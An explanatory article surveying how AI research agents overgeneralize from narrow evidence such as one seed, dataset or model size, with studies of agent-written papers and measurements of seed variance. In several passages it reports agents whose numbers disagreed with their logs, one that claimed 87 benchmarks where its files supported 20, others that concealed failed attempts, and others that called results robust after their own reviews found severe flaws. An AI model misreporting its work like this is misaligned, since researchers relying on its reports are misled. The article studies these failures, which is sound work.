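# When AI research agents turn one seed, one dataset or one model size into a general claim

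## What a single run shows and what a general claim asserts

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and reports the results with little human direction. Its write-up may look like a finished conference paper. The scope of a claim is the range of seeds, datasets, models, sizes and settings over which the writer says it holds. Agents' write-ups, like human ones, sometimes overgeneralize, which means the conclusion has a wider scope than the evidence supports, although the reported numbers are correct. In a typical case, an agent trains one small model once, a new method comes out slightly ahead, and the abstract announces that the method works.

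When an agent makes this mistake, there are fewer checks to catch it before it reaches the reader. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who read an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files behind it.

### From idea to write-up

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, divide an agent's work into six stages: forming a hypothesis and a plan, searching the literature, writing and running the code, interpreting the output, writing the report, and reviewing that report. In their tests, each agent received a short statement of what was known and unresolved in a field, and a computer to run code on. It then worked alone until it submitted a report or ran out of budget, after about 92 steps on average.

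In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and rented graphics processors. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments, sent drafts to AI reviewing tools and compiled finished papers. Humans stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable rewrite. The original authors then graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

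Most of the experiments discussed here are training runs. A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers called weights, and model size is the number of weights. One of the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues repeated a finding on Qwen models with 3 billion to 14 billion weights, and again on Llama-3, which belongs to a different family. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them as the program goes through a dataset in shuffled order. A seed is the number that starts the program's random generator, so it fixes the initial weights, the data order and the other chance elements. A run is one complete training or evaluation with one seed. Changing only the seed produces a different network with a somewhat different score, and the spread of scores across seeds is the seed variance. The scores usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems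 with a rule for marking the answers.

An agent's behavior also varies by chance, so a claim about what an agent can do needs repeated runs, just as a claim about a training method does. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) studies Station, an environment in which six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another, without internet access or human intervention. On each task whose answer they already knew from a published paper, Du and Chung ran the whole environment three times with different seeds.

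### One result in five sentences

Suppose an agent compares two recipes for training a language model. Recipe A is the standard one, and recipe B shows the model the easy examples first. The agent trains a small model of 150 million weights once with each recipe, using seed 0, and tests both on one reading-comprehension dataset. A scores 61.3 percent and B scores 62.5. The example is invented, but the write-up could report it in any of these ways:

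1. In this run, B scored 1.2 points higher than A.
2. B scores higher than A on this dataset with this model.
3. B scores higher than A on reading comprehension with this model.
4. B scores higher than A on reading comprehension.
5. B improves language models.

The opening sentence records what happened. It can still be wrong, for instance if test questions leaked into the training data, but it makes no claim about runs that never took place.

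To drop "in this run", the writer has to assume that other seeds would also favor B, at least on average. The observed difference is D = δ + e, where δ is B's average advantage over all seeds and e is the effect of chance in this comparison. The agent knows that D = 1.2, but doesn't know δ or e. If scores under each recipe vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the two vary independently, chance alone gives differences with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a gap of 1.2 is unremarkable. If the standard deviation is 0.1 points, the same gap is more than eight times what chance typically produces. The agent can't tell which case applies from one score per recipe, because it takes at least two runs of the same recipe to see any spread. It therefore doesn't know the noise floor, which is the size of difference that chance alone regularly produces between runs.

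Generalizing from this dataset to reading comprehension requires a different assumption, that the dataset is typical of the task. Perhaps most of its answers are in the opening paragraph of the passage, and B teaches the model early in training to look there. Even a thousand runs with different seeds would give a precise estimate of δ only for this dataset.

Dropping "with this model" extends the claim to every other model size and family. The writer now assumes that the advantage neither vanishes nor reverses as models grow. But it might well do so if, for example, a small model needs the easy examples first because it struggles with the hard ones, and a large model doesn't struggle with them.

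The last sentence leaves out almost all the specifics of the result. It no longer mentions recipe A, so the reader cannot tell what B is better than. Because it also drops reading comprehension, the claim now covers translation, arithmetic and programming too. And "improves" suggests that B makes nothing else worse, which the agent never measured.

### The four parts of a claim

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, offers a notation that makes these changes easier to see. Li writes a scientific claim as

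C = Claim(h, s, b, m)

where h is the hypothesis, s the strength of the assertion, b its boundary (the domain, benchmark or population where it should hold) and m its modal status, such as "possible", "supported" or "demonstrated". In the example, h starts as "B gives a higher score than A".

| Step in the example | Part of the claim that changes |
|---|---|
| From this run to other seeds | b takes in all other seeds; s rises from a single observation to a repeatable effect |
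| To other reading-comprehension datasets | b takes in the other datasets |
| To other models and sizes | b takes in the other families and sizes |
| To "B improves language models" | h loses its baseline and its measure; b loses its last limit; s rises to a general rule |

The table omits modal status because it is the same in all five sentences, which are flat assertions. A careful writer would have lowered m as b widened, and would have written that B *may* help on other datasets. (The switch from "scored" to "scores" makes this easy to miss, but that is a separate question of wording.) Li's examples of strength and of modal status overlap, with "supported" and "demonstrated" in both lists, and the two can be hard to separate in practice. The boundary matters most for overgeneralization, and it is also the easiest part to compare with a list of the runs that took place.

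Li then says that evidence E "licenses" a claim C when the support E gives to C covers what C requires, or in symbols Sup(E, C) ⪰ Req(C). Both the support and the requirement depend on the standards of the field and on the test that produced the evidence. Since the relation concerns warrant, a claim can be true and still lack a license. B may be better on every reading-comprehension dataset, but an agent with one run isn't yet justified in saying so. Li calls the shortfall in support "epistemic debt". A writer can remove it by collecting more evidence or by weakening the claim, which includes narrowing b or lowering m.

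Li judges that in machine learning, a benchmark improvement may justify a constrained performance claim, though not necessarily a claim to have discovered a mechanism. That seems right, but the framework does not quantify "constrained". Each field has to define Req(C) for itself, including how many seeds or datasets broader claims need.

Li also separates the literal claim from the implied one. An abstract might state the 1.2 points correctly, with the dataset and the model size, under the title "Easy Examples First Makes Better Language Models". Most readers would then take away the title's general claim, which the evidence doesn't support, even though it supports every sentence in the body.

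### Wrong numbers and wide conclusions

Overgeneralization is easy to confuse with other faults. If the agent never trained a model with recipe B and made up the 62.5, that is fabrication, which Fei and colleagues list as "result hallucination". If the 62.5 is real but comes from a different dataset, or is one seed's score presented as the mean of three, that is what Alfaqeeh and colleagues call misattribution. They found a single seed's value reported as an average, and a paper that claimed ten seeds when the records showed nine. Such misattributions make narrow evidence look broad, but they are still false statements about what the agent did, and they conflict with the logs.

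When an agent overgeneralizes, every number it reports matches the logs. Fei and colleagues likewise separate reports of work the agent never did from overclaiming, where the agent ran the experiment but drew a conclusion that goes beyond what the experiment supports. Their overclaiming category is somewhat broader than overgeneralization because it also includes agents that hide failed attempts.

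Finally, an agent can honestly report a narrow claim. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, had agents search a physics simulation for a way to tell muons from electrons by when their light reaches a detector. One agent chose the skewness of the arrival times, which measures how lopsided their distribution is, and limited its claim to distances below 20 meters. The method degraded at larger distances, and Eulig did not count this as a failure. But limiting a claim's range only protects against errors about that range. Other agents in the study were careful about where their measurement worked but wrongly explained why it worked, which is an error in h.

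Checking a paper's numbers against the logs will not find an overgeneralization, because it tests only whether the numbers match the logged results. The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built works this way. It extracts the numbers in the paper that have a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and looks for each value in the agent's result files. It then measures how many words the text around the number shares with the label on the matching file entry, and does the same for ten slightly altered values as decoys. It certifies the number if the overlap is high enough and the true value scores higher than all the decoys. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified to the right result.

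Alfaqeeh and colleagues say explicitly that the checker certifies "provenance, not correctness". It can certify the 62.5 in the invented write-up because the file contains an entry for recipe B, seed 0, accuracy 0.625. It skips "B improves language models", which contains no number. If the agent writes "B improves language models by 1.2 points", the checker will search for a 1.2 and may well find one. Vaguer wording could lower the word overlap enough to leave the number uncertified, but that proves little, since annotators could trace most of the uncertified numbers too. The checker also skips whole numbers, so it would not check the number of seeds.

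A better checker could compare the seeds, datasets and models in the logs with the scope of the claim in the text, and show where the claim goes beyond what was tested. Deciding whether the evidence justifies the broader claim requires a judgment about noise and about how similar the untested cases are to the tested ones, which the logs do not contain.

In a case from Fei and colleagues, an agent reported that a simple, interpretable model for forecasting the load on heating and cooling systems beat a neural network by 22.4 percent. The agent had calculated the margin correctly, but the neural network had barely trained and did little better than always predicting the average. The margin therefore reflected a broken baseline and gave almost no information about the simple model.

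### What one run can establish

One sound run is enough to prove an existence claim, which states that something can happen. The invented experiment proves that a model with 150 million weights can reach 62.5 percent on this dataset with recipe B. It does not prove that B is better than A on average, even on this dataset, because that claim is about many runs with different seeds.

Studies of agents rely on existence claims too. Eulig ran five episodes for each version of the instructions given to the main model, and says that this supports claims that a failure exists and leaves its frequency open. Fei and colleagues say much the same of earlier case studies, in which a few runs in a single field show that a failure occurs but not how often or in which systems. (Measured rates need larger samples of agent-written papers.)

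One run can also refute a universal claim. In Eulig's simulation, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash argued that light from electrons should always be more spread out in time than light from muons. Its own data showed the opposite order at 20 and at 25 meters, and either result alone refutes the claim. However, as Eulig notes of the checks in the study, a mechanism that predicts correctly at every tested distance may still be wrong. How much a counterexample refutes also depends on what the general claim meant. A single run in which B won refutes the claim that A beats B with every seed, but not the claim that A beats B on average.

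Negative results are the easiest to overgeneralize, because "no method of this kind works" is a universal claim that sounds like a modest report of failure. In the second of the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues ran, the agent had to design a detector that warns when new data no longer resemble the data a model for tables was built on. It tried several signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and argued that no such detector could exist. The agent's script reproduced all its results, so the numbers were not the problem. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called the step from a few failed signals to "there are no signals" a "proof by example" fallacy. The failures ruled out only the signals the agent had tried, and a single working signal would have disproved its claim.

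The agent raised much the same objection before it submitted the paper. In its final self-review, which Kirgis and colleagues present alongside Nguyen's criticism, it wrote that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage".

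## How often agent-written papers rest on narrow evidence and overstate it

Two 2026 studies counted faults across large sets of agent-written work. Neither measured overgeneralization directly, but their counts give some idea of how common it is. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, counted papers with too few experiments. Fei and colleagues counted 45 kinds of failure, several of which involve conclusions that go beyond the results.

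### Papers with too few experiments

Zhang and colleagues gave 13 computer-science topics to three coding agents: Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Codex running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running Moonshot AI's K2.5. In their setup, ResearchArena, each agent picks its own question within the topic, runs the experiments, and writes and revises a paper, with only short written guidelines. Each agent attempted every topic three times, producing 117 papers in total (39 per agent) at roughly $9 each.

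Two of the authors reviewed every paper along with its code, logs and result files. They flagged a paper as underpowered if its experiments were too limited, such as using one small dataset where readers would expect several, one model size where they would expect a range, or one random seed for a comparison that depends on chance. They also flagged papers that presented themselves as pilot or feasibility studies with limited evidence. In total they flagged 58 papers, or 49.6 percent.

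| Agent | Underpowered, CPU topics (15 papers) | Underpowered, GPU topics (24 papers) | Underpowered, all 39 papers | Experiments planned per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13.3% | 33.3% | 25.6% | 10.6 |
| Codex | 40.0% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 5.7 |
| Kimi Code | 66.7% | 91.7% | 82.1% | 13.2 |

The GPU topics, such as computer vision, need graphics processors, unlike the CPU topics, such as compiler optimization. Kimi Code clearly did worst. Claude Code and Codex differ by only six papers, which could easily be chance.

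"Underpowered" has a looser meaning here than in statistics, where power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. Zhang and colleagues judged each paper against what its field would expect and did not calculate power. They also don't report how many of the 58 papers were underpowered for each reason, so most could be single-seed studies or most could be single-dataset studies.

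Some of the narrowness may come from the guidelines, which instructed the agents to "use a fixed random seed for reproducibility" and to use the same seed for the new method and all baselines. An agent could reasonably read this as a request for a single seed, although runs with several fixed seeds are also repeatable. The guidelines also recommended fewer seeds, smaller models or fewer datasets when a plan was too slow for the budget. However, they called for several datasets if the paper claimed generalization, and for the paper to state how many seeds it used. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the guidelines, so the size of this effect is unknown.

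The agents seem to have ended up with thin evidence in different ways. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but failed to run many of them. Codex planned fewer than half as many, and its papers were small by design. Claude Code planned almost as many as Kimi Code but worked for about 13 hours per paper, compared with four for Kimi Code.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether more computing power would help by having Codex repeat the eight GPU topics on eight H100 processors instead of the single, slower A6000 used in the main runs, with a matched budget. The average review score fell slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26 out of 10, and they concluded that compute is not the bottleneck. I think the test supports a weaker conclusion, because they compared review scores rather than the share of underpowered papers, and they tested only Codex, which planned the fewest experiments and so had the least use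 for faster hardware.

The six-day study by Kirgis and colleagues gives better evidence that a lack of resources is not the whole explanation. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, mostly because of small tests with artificial data, even though it had more than 100 hours left. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the experiments were again too small, this time because the agent had spent most of its $3,000 trying out hypotheses and had little left when it began to scale up a candidate.

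*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) also reports experiments that used a single seed. It describes four attempts to have language models take a machine-learning project from idea to paper, too few to estimate a rate.

### Narrow papers that say they are narrow

A paper can be underpowered in this sense without overstating anything. Codex often called its own papers pilots, and at least seven of its 39 titles contain the word "pilot" or "feasibility". One title describes a "12-Item Executable Pilot" on accepted answers from the programming site Stack Overflow, so readers know that the evidence consists of twelve items. In Li's notation, the boundary b is narrow, so the claim requires little support, and a small experiment may well provide it. Zhang and colleagues would still count such a paper as underpowered because their definition includes self-declared pilots.

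The 49.6 percent is therefore the share of papers with narrow evidence. An unknown share of those papers made claims as narrow as their evidence. The figure also leaves out any paper that tested, say, ten datasets and three model sizes but still claimed more than its results support.

A label can also state only some of a paper's limits. The title of another Codex paper is a question about whether a certain adjustment helps CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and the answer in the subtitle is a negative result on CIFAR-C, a set of small, deliberately corrupted images. The subtitle limits the answer to one dataset but doesn't mention that the agent tested only one version of CLIP, so a reader could still take the result to cover all versions.

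Codex was more cautious and also more accurate. Numbers or settings disagreed with the artifacts in 5 percent of its papers, against 31 percent for Claude Code and 77 percent for Kimi Code. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to Codex's smaller experiments, which seems plausible, since an agent that promises little has less reason to invent results. But this caution also means that Codex's papers offer little. None of the 117 papers, from any agent, reached the standard of a leading conference.

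Some papers made narrow evidence look broad by misstating it. A Claude Code paper on compilers reported tests on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20.

### Conclusions that go beyond the results

Fei and colleagues examined the claims themselves, using AutoResearchEval, their collection of 800 trajectories. Each trajectory is the complete record of one attempt at one task, with its code, data, logs and report. Eight combinations of a model and the software that runs it each attempted the same 100 tasks once. A judge agent built on Claude Opus 5 then checked every trajectory for 45 kinds of failure, five of which relate to narrow evidence or overstated claims.

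| Failure pattern | What it covers | Share of trajectories | Range across the eight combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected self-awareness | The agent identifies a severe flaw and delivers the result without fixing it | 82.5% | 60–92% |
| Overclaiming and selective narrative | It exaggerates findings and conceals negative results or failed attempts | 78.1% | 69–88% |
| Method-conclusion disconnect | It makes bold claims that do not follow from the output | 77.5% | 72–81% |
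| Omission of critical limitations | It leaves out limitations that invalidate the findings | 62.2% | 52–79% |
| Statistical misuse | It draws conclusions without significance tests or measures of uncertainty | 51.9% | 44–71% |

Better models did not overclaim less. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest failures overall, but the judge found overclaiming in 86 of its 100 trajectories, more than for any other model except Gemini 3.5 Flash. The small GPT-5 mini had the lowest count, 69, possibly because 44 of its runs stopped early and so had fewer findings to exaggerate.

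None of the 45 definitions describes a claim that is broader than its evidence. Fei and colleagues illustrate overclaiming with an agent that compared two image detectors and announced a 9.8-fold improvement. Both detectors were nearly useless, scoring about 0.015 and 0.15 on a scale where a usable one scores well above 0.5. The agent exaggerated the result's importance, but this has little to do with how many datasets or models it tried.

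Clear cases of narrow evidence turn up under other headings. One agent tried to reproduce a method that guides a robot's grasp. To save computing time, it shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained for 12 passes through the data, where the original researchers had used 139. None of its grasps succeeded, compared with 82 to 91 percent in the original work, and it declared the hypothesis false "in its strong form". Fei and colleagues classify this as misjudged feasibility, but the agent also drew a general negative conclusion from one small model.

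In a case filed under statistical misuse, another agent compared how rating agencies score companies. It had 17 ratings of five companies, and some pairs of agencies had only two companies in common. For those pairs it reported correlations of exactly 1 or −1. Two points always lie on a straight line, so a correlation from two companies with different scores is always 1 or −1 and is not evidence of how the agencies' ratings relate.

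The case most relevant to seeds is one that Fei and colleagues use to illustrate uncorrected self-awareness. Claude Opus 4.8 simulated a reaction that can produce two mirror-image forms of a molecule and estimated the energy difference that favors one of them. In its own review, the agent noted that single estimates scattered by about 9 kilocalories per mole and that one seed had given the wrong sign. Its conclusion still reported a "robust" difference of about 2.0, without mentioning that a different seed could reverse the result.

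The 78.1 percent is not a rate of overgeneralization. Such cases are spread over several patterns, and adding up the related patterns would not give that rate either. The tasks also come from seven scientific fields, including biology and geophysics, so even a correct total would not apply directly to machine-learning papers.

### How far to trust the judge

Fei and colleagues checked the judge against three human experts on 50 trajectories. Over five rounds, the experts labeled the trajectories independently, compared their labels and sharpened the definitions. By the end, their Cohen's kappa was 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's kappa with the experts was 0.75 for individual patterns. A language model that read only the transcript, in a single pass, reached 0.53, which suggests that access to the files helps a good deal.

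The experts had marked 85.4 percent of the failures that the judge marked, and the judge found 80.7 percent of the failures that the experts had marked. The judge therefore marked slightly fewer failures than the experts did, so it was not harsher than them on this sample.

Agreement might be lower on new trajectories, because the experts had refined the definitions on the same 50. Fei and colleagues also report agreement only for all patterns together, so the figure for overclaiming could be higher or lower than the average. They are less confident in the group of patterns that includes uncorrected self-awareness.

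A larger difficulty is that the judge had a quota. It was instructed to find 25 to 40 distinct problems per trajectory, with some allowance for runs that had little in them. An automatic checker normally rejected a report with fewer than 28, and the next attempt then had to contain at least five more than the last. The checker also required at least three problems from the writing stage. The taxonomy has only four patterns for that stage, and two of them are overclaiming and omitted limitations. The quota did not dictate the rates, because several problems can share a pattern and a problem can have no pattern. But it must have raised the rates if the judge would otherwise have stopped sooner. The comparison with the experts can't rule this out, because the experts worked under the same rubric and may have searched just as hard.

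So the 78.1 percent is best read as the share of trajectories in which a determined auditor finds at least one exaggeration. The share whose main conclusion is wrong or badly overstated could be much lower.

The agent's instructions, which Fei and colleagues reproduce, also help explain the highest rate in the table. The agent had to reread its finished report as a skeptical reviewer, append a review, and name "the single weakest point in the argument". It was not told to run another experiment or rewrite the abstract afterwards, only to hedge the one-sentence conclusion if the evidence was weak. An agent that followed these steps would record a serious flaw in nearly every run but leave the report itself unchanged unless it took the initiative to revise it.

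That does not make the finding trivial. In the heating and cooling case, the agent's review called its headline result "uninterpretable" because of the broken baseline, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4 percent margin. The agent had the information it needed to write a more modest abstract. (Whether a stricter procedure would make it do so is a question about remedies, which come later.)

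### What closer reading found

Kirgis and colleagues avoided the problem of a quota by asking people who knew the subject to review the work. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave the agents' versions 2 and 1 out of 6. Nguyen criticized a central claim of the detector paper as "proof by example", so overgeneralization was a main reason for that paper's rejection.

The same review points to a second gap in the evidence. The agent proposed a detector that does not use the model's internals and reported that it beat two established methods, but it had compared them only on data with artificial changes. On data that had changed naturally, the detector's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing, and the agent did not test the established methods on that data.

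Yet the agents were not trying to sell a result. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and the raw model output and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. The agents started with more attractive claims but dropped them when the tests failed. When AI reviewers criticized the papers, the agents narrowed their claims and added so many caveats that one human reviewer complained the hedging obscured what the agent had found. Evidently, a paper can hedge too much in most of its sentences and still overgeneralize its main claim.

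The design may have encouraged this. The agents had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had nothing to say, so an agent with a few failed attempts had a reason to present them as a finding. The study covered only two research questions and five runs, including pilots, which is too few to estimate how often this happens. Another example comes from outside the papers. When Kirgis and colleagues asked another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the agents' instructions using logs of the pilot runs, it made broad changes based on a single case.

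Epoch AI's "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both write-ups overstated the results. Because the write-ups can be compared with measured gains, the finding of overstatement does not depend on a reviewer's taste. But two models on one problem make a small sample, and a write-up can exaggerate the size of a gain without extending it to new datasets or models.

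### Evidence on the other side, and the missing human baseline

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) did not find agents' research overstated. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, they set groups of agents to work on optimization theory and several areas of physical science. They found no major scientific error in the output they had checked, though they estimate that a full review would take months. Some of the results are computer-verified theorems. A theorem states its conditions and its proof covers every case that meets them, so it doesn't generalize from a single run. Their experience is therefore weak evidence about experimental papers. They also argue that a limitation found in one model is evidence about that model at that date. That caution is fair, particularly for ResearchArena, because newer versions of its models have since appeared.

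A more direct challenge comes from a 12-week study of 936 agents, whose papers reportedly scored above human preprints on claim calibration, or how well the strength of the claims fits the evidence. This is compatible with the ResearchArena count, because a twelve-item pilot that is presented as a pilot would be well calibrated but still underpowered. It is harder to reconcile with the rates that Fei and colleagues report. One possible explanation is that agents overclaim often, but less than human researchers do in preprints, many of which have not passed peer review. Another is that the scorers may have read only the text, in which case they would have missed any failed attempts and dropped conditions that the agents did not mention.

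Zhang and colleagues submitted all 117 papers to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the manuscript, along with 200 human papers from ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.59 for the human papers that the conference had accepted and 5.34 for those it had rejected. By this overall score, Claude Code's papers look about as good as typical human submissions, but the score doesn't separately measure how well the evidence supports the claims.

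However, the AI reviewer does not separate accepted human papers from rejected ones well. It scored the two groups only 0.25 points apart, while human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher. Its placement of Claude Code's papers between the two groups is therefore very weak evidence of their quality.

Zhang and colleagues then had the three agents review all 117 papers with access to the artifacts. The average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code's papers, 0.42 for Codex's and 0.86 for Kimi Code's, and experimental rigor received the lowest marks of the nine qualities scored. Zhang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the text alone makes the papers look too good. But the reviewers changed too, and they differed greatly in severity. Codex gave the papers an average of 2.89, while Kimi Code gave the same papers 5.69. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer,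 the scores would have risen for all three agents. A fair test would have the same reviewer score each paper with and without the files. The human auditors' findings from the files, such as the 67 missing benchmarks in the compiler paper, are stronger evidence for opening them.

Only the text-only reviewer evaluated the human papers. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Fei and colleagues applied their own criteria to human work, so there is no human figure to compare with the 49.6 percent or the 78.1 percent. Human researchers also publish results from one dataset or one model size, and an auditor with a quota of 28 problems would surely find exaggerations in many of their papers. These studies show that the agents they tested often worked from narrow evidence and often overstated it, but they don't show whether the agents did so more than people do.

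## How much results change when only the random seed changes

Zhang and colleagues marked down papers that used one random seed for a comparison that depends on chance. How serious that fault is depends on the noise floor, which researchers measure by repeating an experiment and changing only the seed. The noise floor differs greatly between kinds of experiment.

### Where chance enters a run

Each training step builds on the one before, so two networks that start from different random weights usually end with different weights. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data, so less of the starting point is random. LoRA, a common low-compute form of fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights, which are the only ones that start at random.

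The program then adjusts the weights after each small batch of shuffled examples, so a different order produces a different sequence of adjustments. Many programs also crop or flip images at random, or briefly switch off random parts of the network (dropout).

In reinforcement learning (RL), chance also affects what the model learns from. The model attempts a task, acting partly at random, and training makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely. A model that happens to find a good strategy early will repeat it and improve further, while an identical model that misses it may never get a reward to learn from.

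Testing a trained language model also involves chance. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing it at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0, or greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely token, so in theory it gives the same answer every time.

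Language models often give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, where they are set to always choose the most likely token. One likely reason is that computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can vary between processors and even between runs. A rounding difference can flip the choice between two nearly equally likely tokens, and everything after that token may then change. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) recorded 60,000 attempts by coding agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Scores had standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, and attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) also found that scores varied about as widely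 at temperature 0 as at 0.7.

A small test set magnifies all of this. If a model solves question *i* with probability pᵢ, and its successes on different questions are independent, the standard deviation of its score on n questions is

(1/n) × √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Questions that the model always or never solves add nothing to the variance of its score across seeds. If the model has a 30 percent chance of solving each question, the standard deviation of its score is about 8.4 percentage points on a 30-question test and 2.0 points on a 500-question test.

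A training seed fixes the initial weights, the data order, the random changes to images and the dropout. In RL it can also fix the model's attempts, if the software that generates them accepts a seed. An evaluation seed fixes the random draws when the finished model answers test questions, although Potatmitis and colleagues note that most companies selling access to models either offer no such seed or don't guarantee identical results. Neither seed controls rounding on the hardware, and usually neither controls which examples are in the training and test sets, because most benchmarks come with a fixed split. Readers therefore need to know whether "we ran three seeds" means three trained models or one model tested three times.

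Fixing the seed makes a run easier to repeat but does not make its score more typical. Using seed 0 for both methods, as the guidelines in ResearchArena required, does not cancel out chance either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) confirmed an earlier finding that training is extremely sensitive to its starting point. Changing a single bit in the initial weights can make two networks disagree as much as changing the seed does, though this depends on how long training lasts. A new training method changes far more than one bit, so its run will soon diverge from the baseline's even with the same seed.

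### The first measurements

RL researchers met the problem early. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, used an algorithm called TRPO to teach a simulated animal to run. They trained it ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average learning curves were so far apart that a statistical test gave p = 0.0016 for a difference between them. A researcher who had labeled one group "old method" and the other "new method" could have announced an improvement. At the time, papers often averaged fewer than five runs. (Ten runs can be split in half in 126 ways, so one striking split proves that this can happen without showing how often.)

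In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much different sources of chance changed the results on five tasks, including image classification, language understanding and predicting how protein fragments bind to immune molecules. For each source, they ran the training 200 times, changing that source and holding the others constant. Drawing a new sample of the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. The total variation was similar in size to the improvements that successive papers had reported on the same tasks. An experiment that varies only the training seed therefore tends to underestimate how much the result could change.

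In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier with 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The average accuracy was 90.02 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.23 points, but the worst seed scored 89.01 and the best 90.83. That gap of 1.82 points is about what one would expect from 10,000 draws from a bell curve with that standard deviation, so the number of seeds tried is enough to explain it, without any seed being special. Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained models on ImageNet, a much larger collection, with 50 seeds each. The standard deviation fell to about 0.1 points and the gap between best and worst to about 0.4, still close to the half point that reviewers at leading conferences would take seriously.

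Picard acknowledges that the CIFAR-10 networks performed well below the best of their day, and that better training might shrink the spread. The ImageNet figure may be too low, because all 50 runs started from the same pretrained weights and the seed affected only the last layer and the order of the data.

### Reasoning tests and coding agents

Many papers in 2025 measured mathematical reasoning in language models with AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, using 20 evaluation seeds for each. They didn't retrain the models, so all the variation came from how a finished model happened to answer. They describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure looks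 more like the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In their main results, which use ten seeds per model, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 run from 3.3 to 7.7 points for the 1.5-billion-weight models in the DeepSeek R1 family.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested whether published RL methods had improved the smallest R1 model. One group, OpenRS, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several competitions. In the repeated tests, the original model averaged 28.7 percent on AIME 2024, and the three OpenRS models averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 percent. Hochlehnert and colleagues did not find these differences statistically significant. Hardware also affected the results. When they ran the same model on five computer clusters, its average score on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points.

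Hochlehnert and colleagues also stress that most of the claimed gains lie within the range of scores the original model can reach by luck. That comparison is a good warning about single runs, but it can be too strict for averages, because the average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as one run. A model called DeepScaleR, for example, averaged 37.0 percent, which the original model could reach in a lucky run, but they accept its improvement as real. Fine-tuning on worked solutions also produced gains large enough to stand out from the noise, as did RL on models that had not already learned to reason.

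Coding benchmarks have more questions and less noise, but researchers also compete over smaller gains. In *SERA*, a paper on training coding agents cheaply, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) evaluated 78 experimental conditions with three seeds each. They reported a median standard deviation of 1.2 points and a range of 0.5 to 3.0. They put the typical improvement in this field at 1 to 3 points, so many reported gains are no larger than the ordinary difference between two runs.

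In one experiment by Shen and colleagues, the best setting depended on the seed. Some training examples were too long for the model's memory, so the researchers cut them short and tested how much of an example must remain for it to be useful. With seeds 1 and 2, examples that kept about 95 percent of their steps gave the best model. With seed 3, 92 percent was best, and 95 percent did 2.2 points worse. An agent that had run only seed 3 would have recommended 92 percent and had correct numbers to support it.

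Their tables also show that three runs give a poor estimate of the noise. In one condition the standard deviation was 0.00, presumably because the three runs happened to solve the same number of problems. On a subset of 44 problems from one software project, it reached 6.95, well above the range they gave for the whole study. Their larger effects still exceeded the noise. Training on their data beat an earlier method by 4.7 points with the same teacher model and number of examples, about four times the typical standard deviation.

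Potatmitis and colleagues ran each of ten prompting strategies 30 times. On a question-answering test, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in 77 percent of single-run matchups, so someone who compared the two once would pick the worse one almost a quarter of the time.

### When the trained model itself changes

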